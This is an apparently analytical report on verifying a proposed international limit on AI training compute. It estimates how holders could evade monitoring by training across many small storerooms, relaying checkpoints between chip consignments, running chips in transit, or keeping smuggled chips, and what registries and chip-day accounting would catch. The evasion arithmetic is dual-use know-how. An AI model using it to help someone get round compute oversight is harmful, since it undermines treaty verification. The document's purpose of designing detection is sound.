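On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama-2-70B scored 84.3%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distributed training because Covenant-72B also had newer training data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

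Other runs show that a model's size alone is weak evidence of its capability. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research's network trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on four-choice questions. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit network.

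A later run, Orion-100B, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in five American data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest publicly announced run of its kind and puts its speed at about 65% of that of centralised training. TAO Daily covers the cryptocurrency network that hosted both Orion and Covenant, so it has a reason to present the run favourably. The record is for model size rather than computation. The 48 A100s amount to about 15 H100-equivalents, fewer than each of the hundred storerooms would hold, and at 65% of normal speed they would need about four years to match Covenant-72B's computation.

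Training can span long distances if the network links are good enough. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. But that run used about 3,000 accelerators in purpose-built facilities, so it is poor evidence of how well chips in storerooms would perform.

### How far the method scales

Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of today's leading models but unlikely to reach that scale this decade. As of its December 2025 analysis, the largest completed internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Training computation had been growing about 20-fold a year for these runs and about fivefold a year for leading models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that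 volunteer networks can gather enough chips to keep growing so fast.

That doubt is less reassuring for stored chips, because a state or a large cloud company already has them. The holder also doesn't have to match the leading models to break an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a view that it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, but Covenant-72B has already reached half of the Strict Threshold.

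The more relevant limit is that adding sites makes each one less useful. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that trend continued, the divisor would be about 2.5 for 100 sites and six for 10,000.

Rahman estimates the same loss in more detail by multiplying several factors. In the runs he models, infrequent exchanges lose about 2 to 10% of the computation and compression loses about 1%. Averaging many copies trained on different text causes the largest loss, between 10 and 85%, which grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. In his simulator, 101 sites training a model of 160 billion parameters retain only 26% of their nominal computation, a larger loss than Epoch AI's trend implies.

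Both estimates extrapolate beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted his main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. Covenant-72B, with up to 20 copies, did somewhat better than the simulator's original assumptions implied, but nobody has published a large run with a hundred copies.

### A hundred storerooms for 60 days

Suppose each storeroom holds 16 H100s in two servers and has about 20 kilowatts of power and matching cooling. Running the chips in all the storerooms for 60 days gives 96,000 chip-days, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the cautious assumptions, the total is 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

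Memory limits the size of the model that a site with 16 H100s can train. Ordinary training of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.12 terabytes, which is a tight fit in the site's 1.28 terabytes because the chips also need space for intermediate results. The largest model such a site can train is 91 billion parameters according to Rahman's simulator, which allots somewhat less memory per parameter. Several sites can split a bigger model, but they then have to exchange intermediate results throughout each training step, and compressing those results makes the training less effective.

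A 70-billion-parameter model is small for this much computation. It would train on about 7.4 trillion tokens, or 105 per parameter, while about 20 per parameter is usually considered optimal for a fixed amount of computation. Rahman's figures suggest that training so far past that ratio wastes about a quarter of the computation.

| Step | Epoch AI's trend | Rahman's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sites for 60 days | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
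| After losing 5.5% of the time to exchanges | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| After the penalty for 100 copies | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
| After the penalty for a model that is too small | 9.5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ |

The result would be about as good as a model that a data centre trained with 6 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The lower figure may be too high, because Rahman's 26% is for a model more than twice as large, and having many copies is more harmful to the training of smaller models. However, a holder with current training data and methods would get a better model from the same computation than Meta did in 2023.

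These penalties reduce the holder's gain, but the chips still perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the Strict Threshold, and all of them count under the agreement.

Exchanging updates also becomes harder with a hundred sites. In Covenant-72B, each site downloaded the updates of all the others. With 100 sites, that would come to about 190 gigabytes per exchange, more than the uncompressed model. The holder would instead need a central server that averages the updates and sends back a single result, or groups of sites that exchange updates more often with each other than with sites outside the group. Rahman's configuration for 101 sites uses such groups.

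Post-training is easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, the sites that generate answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 sites helped improve a finished model with 32 billion parameters. The sites that generated answers used four times as much computation as those that trained the model. A hundred storerooms would pass the Strict Post-training Threshold of 10²³ FLOP in under two days, and most of them would need only enough memory to run the model.

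A few large consignments are a greater concern than many small ones, however. Nine GB200 racks at nine sites provide slightly more computation than the hundred storerooms, and each rack can train a much larger model. Their penalty is about 1.5 on Epoch AI's trend, compared with 2.5 for the storerooms. The holder has to prepare only nine sites, though each needs far more power and cooling. Racks therefore remain the first thing to check, even when they are hundreds of kilometres apart.

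### Consignments that come and go

The calculation assumes that all 100 storerooms are available for the same 60 days. Real shipments would arrive and leave on different dates, which would repeatedly interrupt an ordinary training run.

Low-communication training works well even when participants come and go. Covenant-72B let them join and leave freely. An average of 16.9 sites contributed to each exchange, and at least 70 different sites took part over the whole run. Templar's *Checkpoint One* dates the start of the run to 12 September 2025, and training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 80 days with the average number of sites. The average participant therefore contributed for less than three weeks in total, which is no longer than many custody gaps.

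A new site has to download the current model before it can join the training. Downloading 140 gigabytes takes 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about three hours at 100 megabits per second, which is less time than unpacking the servers takes.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes the need for sites to keep the same pace. A central program updates each fragment of the model once a minimum number of sites have reported, waiting a little longer for others if there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site drops out, the others carry on, and it receives the current fragments when it returns. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of useful computing time from 40% to 86%.

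Google DeepMind designed this for failures in data centres, and its tests used thousands of real chips with simulated breakdowns. Storerooms are less reliable than data centres, but if each one were available for only 45 of the 60 days, the holder would lose roughly a quarter of the computation and still perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. So a verifier can't rely on staggered shipping dates to stop consignments from training a model together.

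### The memory limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids this kind of network. Its definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, so the hundred storerooms would count as one illegal cluster of 1,600 chips. The rule is difficult to enforce because an inspector who finds one site sees only 16 chips, within the limit, and may not be able to prove that the site belongs to a larger cluster.

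The April 2026 post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses this problem. It adds a memory limit to the limit on computing capacity, so the definition also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The change is meant to cover chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty 80-gigabyte A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they fell below the old limit, but their combined 4,000 gigabytes of memory is enough to train a much larger model at each site and avoid some of the penalties. Under the new definition, a site can have only 16 such chips without registering, which cuts its computing capacity by two-thirds.

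MIRI estimated that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a leading model at small sites, and requires five times as many. In the full report, which followed in May, Rahman kept the factor of five but put the extra cost at about 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman also wrote that the change cuts the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

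The new limit makes no difference to the hundred storerooms, because two H100 servers have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and the rule applies only above that. It matters more for newer chips, since five GB300 accelerators exceed the memory limit, while the computing limit would allow six. As memory per chip grows, the new rule will bring smaller consignments under monitoring.

### Would anyone notice so many sites?

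MIRI gives three reasons to expect that somebody would discover a secret network. States would have found and registered most chips when the agreement began, leaving few for such a network. Technicians would have to visit every site to install and maintain it, and any of them could report it. Inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice and find evidence that leads to the other sites.

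The post mentions tens of thousands of sites, but Rahman's own results require far fewer. In his simulation, two sites of 16 H100s, with hardware costing $1.6 million, exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Reaching 10²⁵ takes 34 sites, and reaching 10²⁶ takes 4,706. The argument that training would require too many sites is convincing for 10²⁶ FLOP, but it fails for the Strict Threshold if the holder has two years.

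Custody gaps usually last weeks, which gives the verifier one advantage: a large training run would need many sites running at the same time. The table shows how many sites of 16 H100s it would take to perform 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, under the default assumptions and without any penalties. Under the cautious assumptions, the number of sites falls by a factor of 2.5.

| Length of gap | Sites for 10²⁴ FLOP | Sites for 10²⁵ FLOP |
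|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 131 | 1,307 |
| 30 days | 61 | 610 |
| 60 days | 31 | 305 |
| 740 days | 3 | 25 |

Crews would have to set up and dismantle 131 sites within two weeks, and the time spent on set-up would raise the number of sites needed. If each site needed two people and no crew handled more than two sites, the work would take more than 130 people. A two-year network might need only a handful of people for the same computation, so the whistleblower argument is much stronger for short gaps.

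Inspections, by contrast, could be too infrequent or too late to stop the training. Rahman points to the inspections of nuclear sites that the United States and Russia carried out from 2011 to 2022, about 18 a year. At that rate, a verifier would make fewer than one visit in two weeks and about three in 60 days. A technician's report might also arrive after the servers were back in their boxes. Somebody could still be punished, but the trained model would already exist and could be copied in minutes.

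How well detection works also depends on who holds the chips. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private organisations but weak against states, which can choose loyal staff and punish their families. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private organisations and moderately effective against states. Looking for suspicious purchases, which he also suggests, would not help with consignments, because the holder has the chips legally and buys nothing unusual.

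But with a registry, the verifier knows which consignments are unobserved and for how long, which it would not know for smuggled chips. One server spending two weeks in storage is unremarkable, but shipping records would show if 60 consignments of 16 chips all passed through the same holder's storerooms in the same month. That many chips are enough to reach the Strict Threshold.

A verifier should therefore add up each holder's unobserved chip-days instead of judging each consignment separately. Each holder's total should stay below 29,300 chip-days, or 11,700 on the cautious assumptions. This total excludes the clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents that anyone may own without monitoring, which a holder could connect to the same training run.

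## A model passed from one shipment to the next

A custody gap ends when the chips arrive, but the holder can save a checkpoint of a training run, deliver the chips on schedule, and resume the run on the next shipment weeks later. The checkpoint doesn't deteriorate, so the pause only delays the run. This method also avoids the loss that comes from averaging copies trained at many sites, because there is only one copy.

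### What the holder has to carry

A checkpoint takes up at most 16 bytes per parameter, which is the amount of memory training needs. The table assumes a portable drive that copies one gigabyte per second, which good ones can do.

| Parameters | Full checkpoint | Copying to a drive | Sending at 1 Gbit/s | Sending at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.1 terabytes | 19 minutes | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
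| 300 billion | 4.8 terabytes | 80 minutes | 11 hours | 4.4 days |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 10.7 terabytes | 3 hours | 24 hours | 10 days |

Even the largest of these fits on two drives small enough for a coat pocket, so a verifier can't expect to intercept it.

Engineers have reportedly already carried AI work between countries this way. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government was still checking the report. Zuhair reported on the technology site Wccftech that the drives held more than 80 terabytes in total. That is enough space for seven checkpoints of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

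Restarting training on the same kind of chip is routine, since large runs do it after every failure. If the next consignment has more or fewer chips, the training software has to divide the checkpoint differently and someone has to adjust its settings. Moving from H100 servers to a GB200 rack would take more tuning. Moving from NVIDIA's chips to Google's or Huawei's would mean rewriting and retesting much of the code. There seem to be no published measurements of how much time or work these moves take. The calculations below assume that each handover between NVIDIA machines takes a day. The first move to another maker's chips might take weeks, though programmers could do most of that work before the consignment arrived.

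### How separate gaps add up

In a relay, each consignment loses running time to the handover as well as to set-up. Suppose a consignment of 1,000 H100-equivalents has a 14-day gap, of which set-up takes five days and the handover one. The remaining eight days yield 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the Strict Threshold. Four such consignments yield 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a holder who handles one a month would pass the threshold in the fourth month. On the cautious assumptions, two consignments are enough to pass it.

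A run can also be passed between single racks, but it accumulates computation slowly. If filling, testing and draining take four of a GB200 rack's 14 days and the handover takes one, the rack yields 5.6 × 10²² FLOP. At one rack a month, the run would take a year and a half to reach the Strict Threshold, or eight months under the cautious assumptions.

The holder could also bring every consignment to the same building, where the checkpoint, cables and cooling equipment would stay. If set-up and restart took a total of two days instead of six, three consignments of 1,000 chips would be enough. A building's repeated appearance in transport records is therefore more informative than the length of any one stop.

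A time limit on each trip therefore isn't enough. As advised earlier, a verifier has to add up each holder's unobserved chip-days, and the total has to cover years as well as sites, much as nuclear safeguards have to account for material removed a little at a time. Old chip-days lose some value, because training methods improve and a model started three years ago may not be worth finishing. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its thresholds in FLOP, not FLOP per year, so a slow run can still exceed them.

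### How many chips are in transit at once

A relay needs a supply of consignments. The number of chips in transit at any moment follows from how many move in a year and how long each trip takes:

chips in transit = chips moved per year × days in transit ÷ 365

If 5 million H100-equivalents move in a year and each spends 14 days in transit, about 192,000 are in transit at any moment. If a holder secretly ran 1% of them, about 1,900 chips would be running at all times, for a total of 700,000 chip-days a year, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 24 times the Strict Threshold and slightly more than the outside estimate for GPT-4. On the cautious assumptions, the total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

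Each chip in this example runs for at most two weeks. The example uses about 50,000 different chips over the year, and each arrives on time. If set-up took five of every 14 days, the default total would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 1% is only an illustration, and a much smaller share would break the draft's limits. About 2,100 chips running for 14 days each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and that is one in every 2,400 chips shipped that year.

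### Current deliveries

Five million a year was a realistic figure for 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales add up to about 5.3 million H100-equivalents for that year. The totals for the first three quarters of 2025 are 2.7, 3.0 and 3.9 million. Epoch AI later cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million units, according to its *Changelog*. If that cut applies evenly, the total for the third quarter of 2025 falls to about 3.7 million.

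Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas the calculations here use 16-bit speed. The difference is small for most chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. By either measure, one NVIDIA B200 equals about 2.5 H100s.

No full count for 2026 seems to be available, so this estimate extrapolates from past growth. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 9.3 million H100-equivalents, or 37 million a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in that quarter. This is also 2.5 times the 0.8 million that the sales estimates give for the same quarter of 2025, which partly supports the extrapolation.

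Two weeks is a fair guess for transit time, but chips wait longer than that before they run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that makers often count a chip as sold when it reaches a server assembler. The finished server still has to travel to its owner, and installation can take weeks or months more. In one reference scenario, Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation. Under that assumption, only 16 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

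The table applies the formula to both delays.

| Chips moved per year (H100-equivalents) | Delay | Waiting at any moment | FLOP per year if 1% run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million (about the 2024 level) | 14 days | 192,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 15 million (rate in late 2025) | 14 days | 575,000 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 37 million (extrapolated for late 2026) | 14 days | 1.4 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 37 million (extrapolated for late 2026) | 91 days | 9.2 million | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

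The last row exceeds the limit in even the most permissive published proposal for a ban, but it overstates the danger. Part of the 91 days is spent on installation in a data centre, where inspectors could be present. Loose modules on their way to an assembler can't run without host servers. Running 1% of the 9.2 million chips, or 92,000, would need around 92 megawatts, far above the level at which satellites usually detect data centres.

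The world's chips are also divided among many holders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, an average of 14% each. A company that receives 14% of new deliveries would get about 5 million H100-equivalents a year at the extrapolated rate. The first row of the table, which covers the whole world in 2024, would therefore now apply to one large buyer.

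Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. A state that receives 10% of current deliveries would have about 140,000 H100-equivalents in transit at any moment. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year by running about one in every 1,800 chips for two weeks each.

An agreement would probably reduce these flows. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and list two that would cap chip production, one by Scher and colleagues and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They also note that so few factories can make these chips that governments could halt production altogether. The supply of new consignments would then end, and a relay would depend on repairs, relocations and chips still in storage.

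### Moving the chips that already exist

Moving existing chips into monitored data centres would happen only once, but within a few months. At the extrapolated rate, makers delivered another 23 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 43 million. Chips already in large data centres could stay there. As a rough upper figure, suppose that every chip not owned by the five largest owners has to move. These chips make up 29% of the total, or about 12.5 million. This figure includes some chips that could stay, because some of the other owners also have large data centres, but it leaves out chips at the five largest owners' small sites.

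If those chips move over the draft's 120 days and each takes 14 days to arrive, nearly 1.5 million are in transit at once, about as many as in routine deliveries at the late-2026 rate. Running 1% of them would yield 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. If a shortage of data-centre space keeps each chip waiting 90 days instead of 14, the total rises to 3.8 × 10²⁶.

A verifier knows more about some routine deliveries than others beforehand. New chips can have a record that starts at the factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the system through their owners' declarations. If nobody declares a chip, a later count would not show it as missing. A verifier could only partly check the declarations against public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's work, which attributes 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to specific companies, 1.1 million to Chinese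 owners as a group, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

### Why return the chips at all?

A holder who can take chips away for two weeks might be able to keep them. A chip kept for a year can run for 365 days, 26 times as long as one returned after 14 days. About 80 kept chips can reach the Strict Threshold in a year, compared with 2,100 that each run for two weeks. If installation takes five days, the kept chip runs for 360 days and the returned chip for 9, which raises the ratio to 40. On these numbers, temporary use seems to take a lot of effort for little computation.

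The history of US export controls seems to support this objection. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have moved large numbers there permanently. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Known allegations cover about 282,000. Two cases make up nearly 90% of these: servers from Supermicro worth $2.5 billion, and about 50,000 chips that appear to be missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

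The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Its second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells, has a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. The agreement is encouraging, although some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

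Trade statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller amounts in documents that name the chips. It identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. At around $25,000 a chip, the shipments and purchases together come to perhaps 600 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the gap between them and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that such documents capture little of this trade.

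If 660,000 H100-equivalents ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform 8.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 300 times the total in the first row of the table above. Smugglers sold many of these chips to different buyers in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand, so no one model could have been trained on all of them. But even one lot of 2,000 chips would yield 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

The diversions also took a long time to surface. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two people in California allegedly sent restricted chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025. Prosecutors charged them in August 2025, nearly three years after the first alleged shipment. A chip in that shipment could have run for about a thousand days by then, and filing charges does not recover it. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of another Californian company over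 servers worth more than $300 million. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes a long delay between the US government's hold on shipments to the suspected buyer and the public indictment.

This record shows what holders do when nobody regularly counts the chips. Export controls restrict sales but, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, do not verify where a chip ends up. An agreement with a chip registry would verify this. If inspectors count a shipment on arrival, they will notice a missing chip within weeks instead of years.

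Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators, but when NVIDIA catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 drew attention, although Epoch AI says it is possible that none of those chips reached China. If the 50,000 had spent a month running elsewhere and returned before the count, the count would have matched the imports. Epoch AI rates them at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, so they would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that month.

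Counting chips therefore can't catch temporary use, however often inspectors do it, and shipping and payment records wouldn't help much either. Investigators used such records to reconstruct the smuggling cases because they led to buyers who should not have had the chips. In temporary use, the buyer on the invoice is the real buyer. The remaining evidence might be an unexplained stop, an electricity bill or a witness.

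### When each route matters

Keeping the chips is the greater danger while the registry is incomplete, as it would be when an agreement starts, because undeclared chips can run for years and 80 of them are enough for the Strict Threshold. It is also the greater danger if the holder doesn't mind being found out. A count reveals missing chips but doesn't stop them from running, so a state about to leave the agreement has little reason to return them.

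Temporary use becomes more attractive as chip counting improves. It suits a state that wants to remain a member in good standing, or a freight or storage company that doesn't own the chips and has to deliver them. The holder would need large consignments, long or frequent gaps, and a site with power ready. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need 2,100 chips for two weeks each, a small fraction of the chips a large buyer receives in a year. At 10²⁷, it would need 2.1 million chips for two weeks each, and could get the same amount of computation by keeping 80,000 chips for a year.

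The two routes also need different checks. A registry with counts at each delivery deals with missing chips, and is most useful in the first months, when millions of existing chips have to be declared. For chips that come back, the verifier needs evidence of whether they ran in each consignment, because a model can be passed from one consignment to the next.

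## Running an existing model instead of training one

Instead of training a model, the holder could use the chips to run one that somebody has already trained, which is called inference. A finished model starts producing answers within minutes of loading, whereas a training run that stops halfway may leave only a checkpoint.

### Why inference suits a short gap

An 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes. A portable drive that copies one gigabyte per second can load it in 11 minutes, and every hour of running after that produces output the holder can use.

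Machines also don't have to work together, because each server or rack can answer different questions. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that four linked GB300 racks produced 99% of four times one rack's output. Four unconnected racks with separate lists of questions should do about as well.

Running the servers independently shortens set-up. In the warehouse case, connecting 10,000 accelerators took five of the 20 set-up days. Skipping that step leaves 15 days of running in a 30-day gap instead of ten, and each server can start as soon as it has power and cooling. Failures also do less damage. A broken link can stop an entire training run, but if one of 1,250 independent servers fails, the holder loses less than 0.1% of the output and the answers that server was generating.

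### Weights, memory and a way to move text

Whoever holds the chips needs the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1. A developer that keeps its weights private can run its own model on chips in storage, but a freight company can't run that model without a copy of the weights.

The weights must also fit in the accelerators' memory. Inference takes half a byte to two bytes per parameter, compared with about 16 for training. Even so, the 8-bit copy of R1 is slightly too big for an eight-H100 server, though it fits in an eight-H200 server, which has about 1.1 terabytes. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested R1 on 16 H100s and on only four accelerators in a GB300 rack. A 4-bit copy of about 336 gigabytes would fit in one H100 server, probably with some loss of accuracy.

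DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its developers store most of them in 4-bit format, so the parameters take up at least 0.8 terabytes. The cloud company Lambda lists one server with eight B200 chips as the minimum for running the model.

Serving many users takes more memory than the weights alone, because the chips also store a record of each conversation to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip-testing firm SemiAnalysis, describes eight B300s running 384 coding agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor. The chips' memory held about 43 million tokens of context, or 112,000 per agent.

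Moving text in and out is easy. At two bytes per token, the fastest GB300 rack result below amounts to 11 megabits a second, which an ordinary broadband connection can carry. Two weeks of output would take up 1.6 terabytes, so the holder could also carry questions in and answers out on a drive. A storage room with no internet connection therefore protects less against inference than against training across many sites, though it would still prevent agents from using anything online.

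### How many tokens in 14 days

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its own service in early 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports from these figures that each server of eight H800s produced 14,800 output tokens a second while generating answers. At that rate, one server would produce about 18 billion tokens in 14 days.

But a single server in a storeroom could not match this, because DeepSeek spread each copy of the model over many servers. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. According to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), one token needs only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, but a large batch of different questions uses nearly all of them, so the chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory unless many more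 chips share the work.

The 14,800 figure also leaves out servers that were doing other work. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025), a repost of DeepSeek's own account, reports that over a full day in February 2025 the service generated 168 billion tokens on an average of 226.75 servers, or about 8,600 tokens a second per server. This average includes quieter hours and presumably the servers that read users' inputs.

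Other engineers soon did better with public software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server on 12 servers with eight H100s each. These servers were also linked, and separate machines processed the inputs and generated the answers.

The newest results come from MLPerf, a set of tests that the industry consortium MLCommons organises. Chip makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own equipment under common rules. This makes the results comparable, but they come from experts who want a high score. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from the September 2026 round for R1, which answers questions in mathematics, science and programming. The table uses the offline version of the test, in which nobody is waiting for an answer, so the machine can work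 through a long list of questions in whatever order is fastest. The H200 figure is from NVIDIA in 2025, and MLCommons did not verify it.

| Machine running DeepSeek-R1 or V3 | Output tokens a second | Tokens in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H800s, DeepSeek's full-day average (2025) | 8,600 | 10 billion |
| Eight H800s, DeepSeek, while generating (2025) | 14,800 | 18 billion |
| Eight H100s, one of 12 linked servers (2025) | 22,300 | 27 billion |
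| Eight H200s (2025) | 10,000 | 12 billion |
| Eight B200s (2026) | 58,900 | 71 billion |
| GB200 rack, a quarter of a four-rack system (2026) | 523,000 | 632 billion |
| GB300 rack, a quarter of a four-rack system (2026) | 676,000 | 818 billion |
| Vera Rubin rack, preview result (2026) | 1.18 million | 1.4 trillion |

Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* reports 674,000 tokens a second from a single rack in the previous round, so the GB300 figure doesn't depend on linking four racks.

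Longer inputs reduce these totals considerably. Each request in SemiAnalysis's independent tests has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a peak of 2,965 tokens a second per chip, counting both. About a ninth of those are output, so eight chips would generate 3.2 billion output tokens in 14 days, roughly a quarter of the table's H200 figure. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a peak of 1,376, or 1.5 billion output tokens from eight chips in the same period. That page also lists a response time of 0.2 milliseconds, probably a mistake in the units, so its other numbers may also be wrong. Both tests include systems of several servers.

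Memory matters more when users want fast answers. If each user must receive 50 tokens a second, an H200 handles 13 times as many tokens as an H100, although the two have the same arithmetic speed. A verifier who measures a consignment only in H100-equivalents would miss this difference.

Software also affects the totals. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4-Pro after its release in April. On the first day, AMD's MI355X chips gave each user only one or two tokens a second, and AMD's engineers raised the chips' throughput more than 100-fold in about a month. On NVIDIA's B200, output per megawatt rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second in six weeks. Most of these improvements are now in free public software, so a holder doesn't need to repeat the work. Because they change how many tokens a unit of electricity produces,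 a verifier can't convert a store's electricity use into tokens at a fixed rate.

### Agent-hours and attempts

A machine's output is easier to picture as the number of agents it can serve at once than as billions of tokens. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measures this number with a test called AA-AgentPerf. The test replays recorded sessions in which agents fix problems in public code, and adds agents until the system can no longer serve them fast enough.

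NVIDIA reports that each GB300 in a rack supports 57.5 agents running V4-Pro, and each H200 supports 1.4. At that rate, a full rack supports 4,140 agents and eight H200s support 11. Each GB300 supports 41 times as many agents as an H200 but does only about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations. Shan and colleagues attribute the rack's advantage to the fast links between its 72 accelerators, which let them share the model's experts without using slower network equipment. The GB300's larger memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic also help.

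The table converts these results into the work agents could do in two weeks, assuming that each agent writes 30 tokens a second without pausing and that a long software task takes an agent eight hours. Published tests of agents often set a token budget for each attempt, and the last row uses a budget of 10 million generated tokens as an illustration.

| In 14 days | Eight H200s | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
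| Agents at once | 11 | 4,140 |
| Agent-hours | 3,800 | 1.4 million |
| Eight-hour software tasks attempted | 470 | 174,000 |
| Tokens generated | 0.4 billion | 150 billion |
| Attempts at 10 million tokens each | 40 | 15,000 |

The table counts attempts and does not estimate how many would succeed. The rack's 1.4 million agent-hours equal the hours 700 people work in a year, but an agent can write a page in seconds and then spend an hour on a mistake a person would notice at once. Agents also often repeat one another's work, so 15,000 attempts at one problem are much less useful than one attempt at each of 15,000 problems. The same limits on the number of attempts would apply if a holder used the chips for security-related tasks.

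The agent counts are probably too high for demanding work. Inputs in AA-AgentPerf average 27,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, which compares AMD and NVIDIA chips, describes real coding sessions with a median of 88,000 tokens, and a tenth of them exceed 272,000. The agents may also run more slowly than NVIDIA's post implies. It says that agents in the slowest tier must receive 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis's page says 20. At 20, the same number of agents would generate a third fewer tokens.

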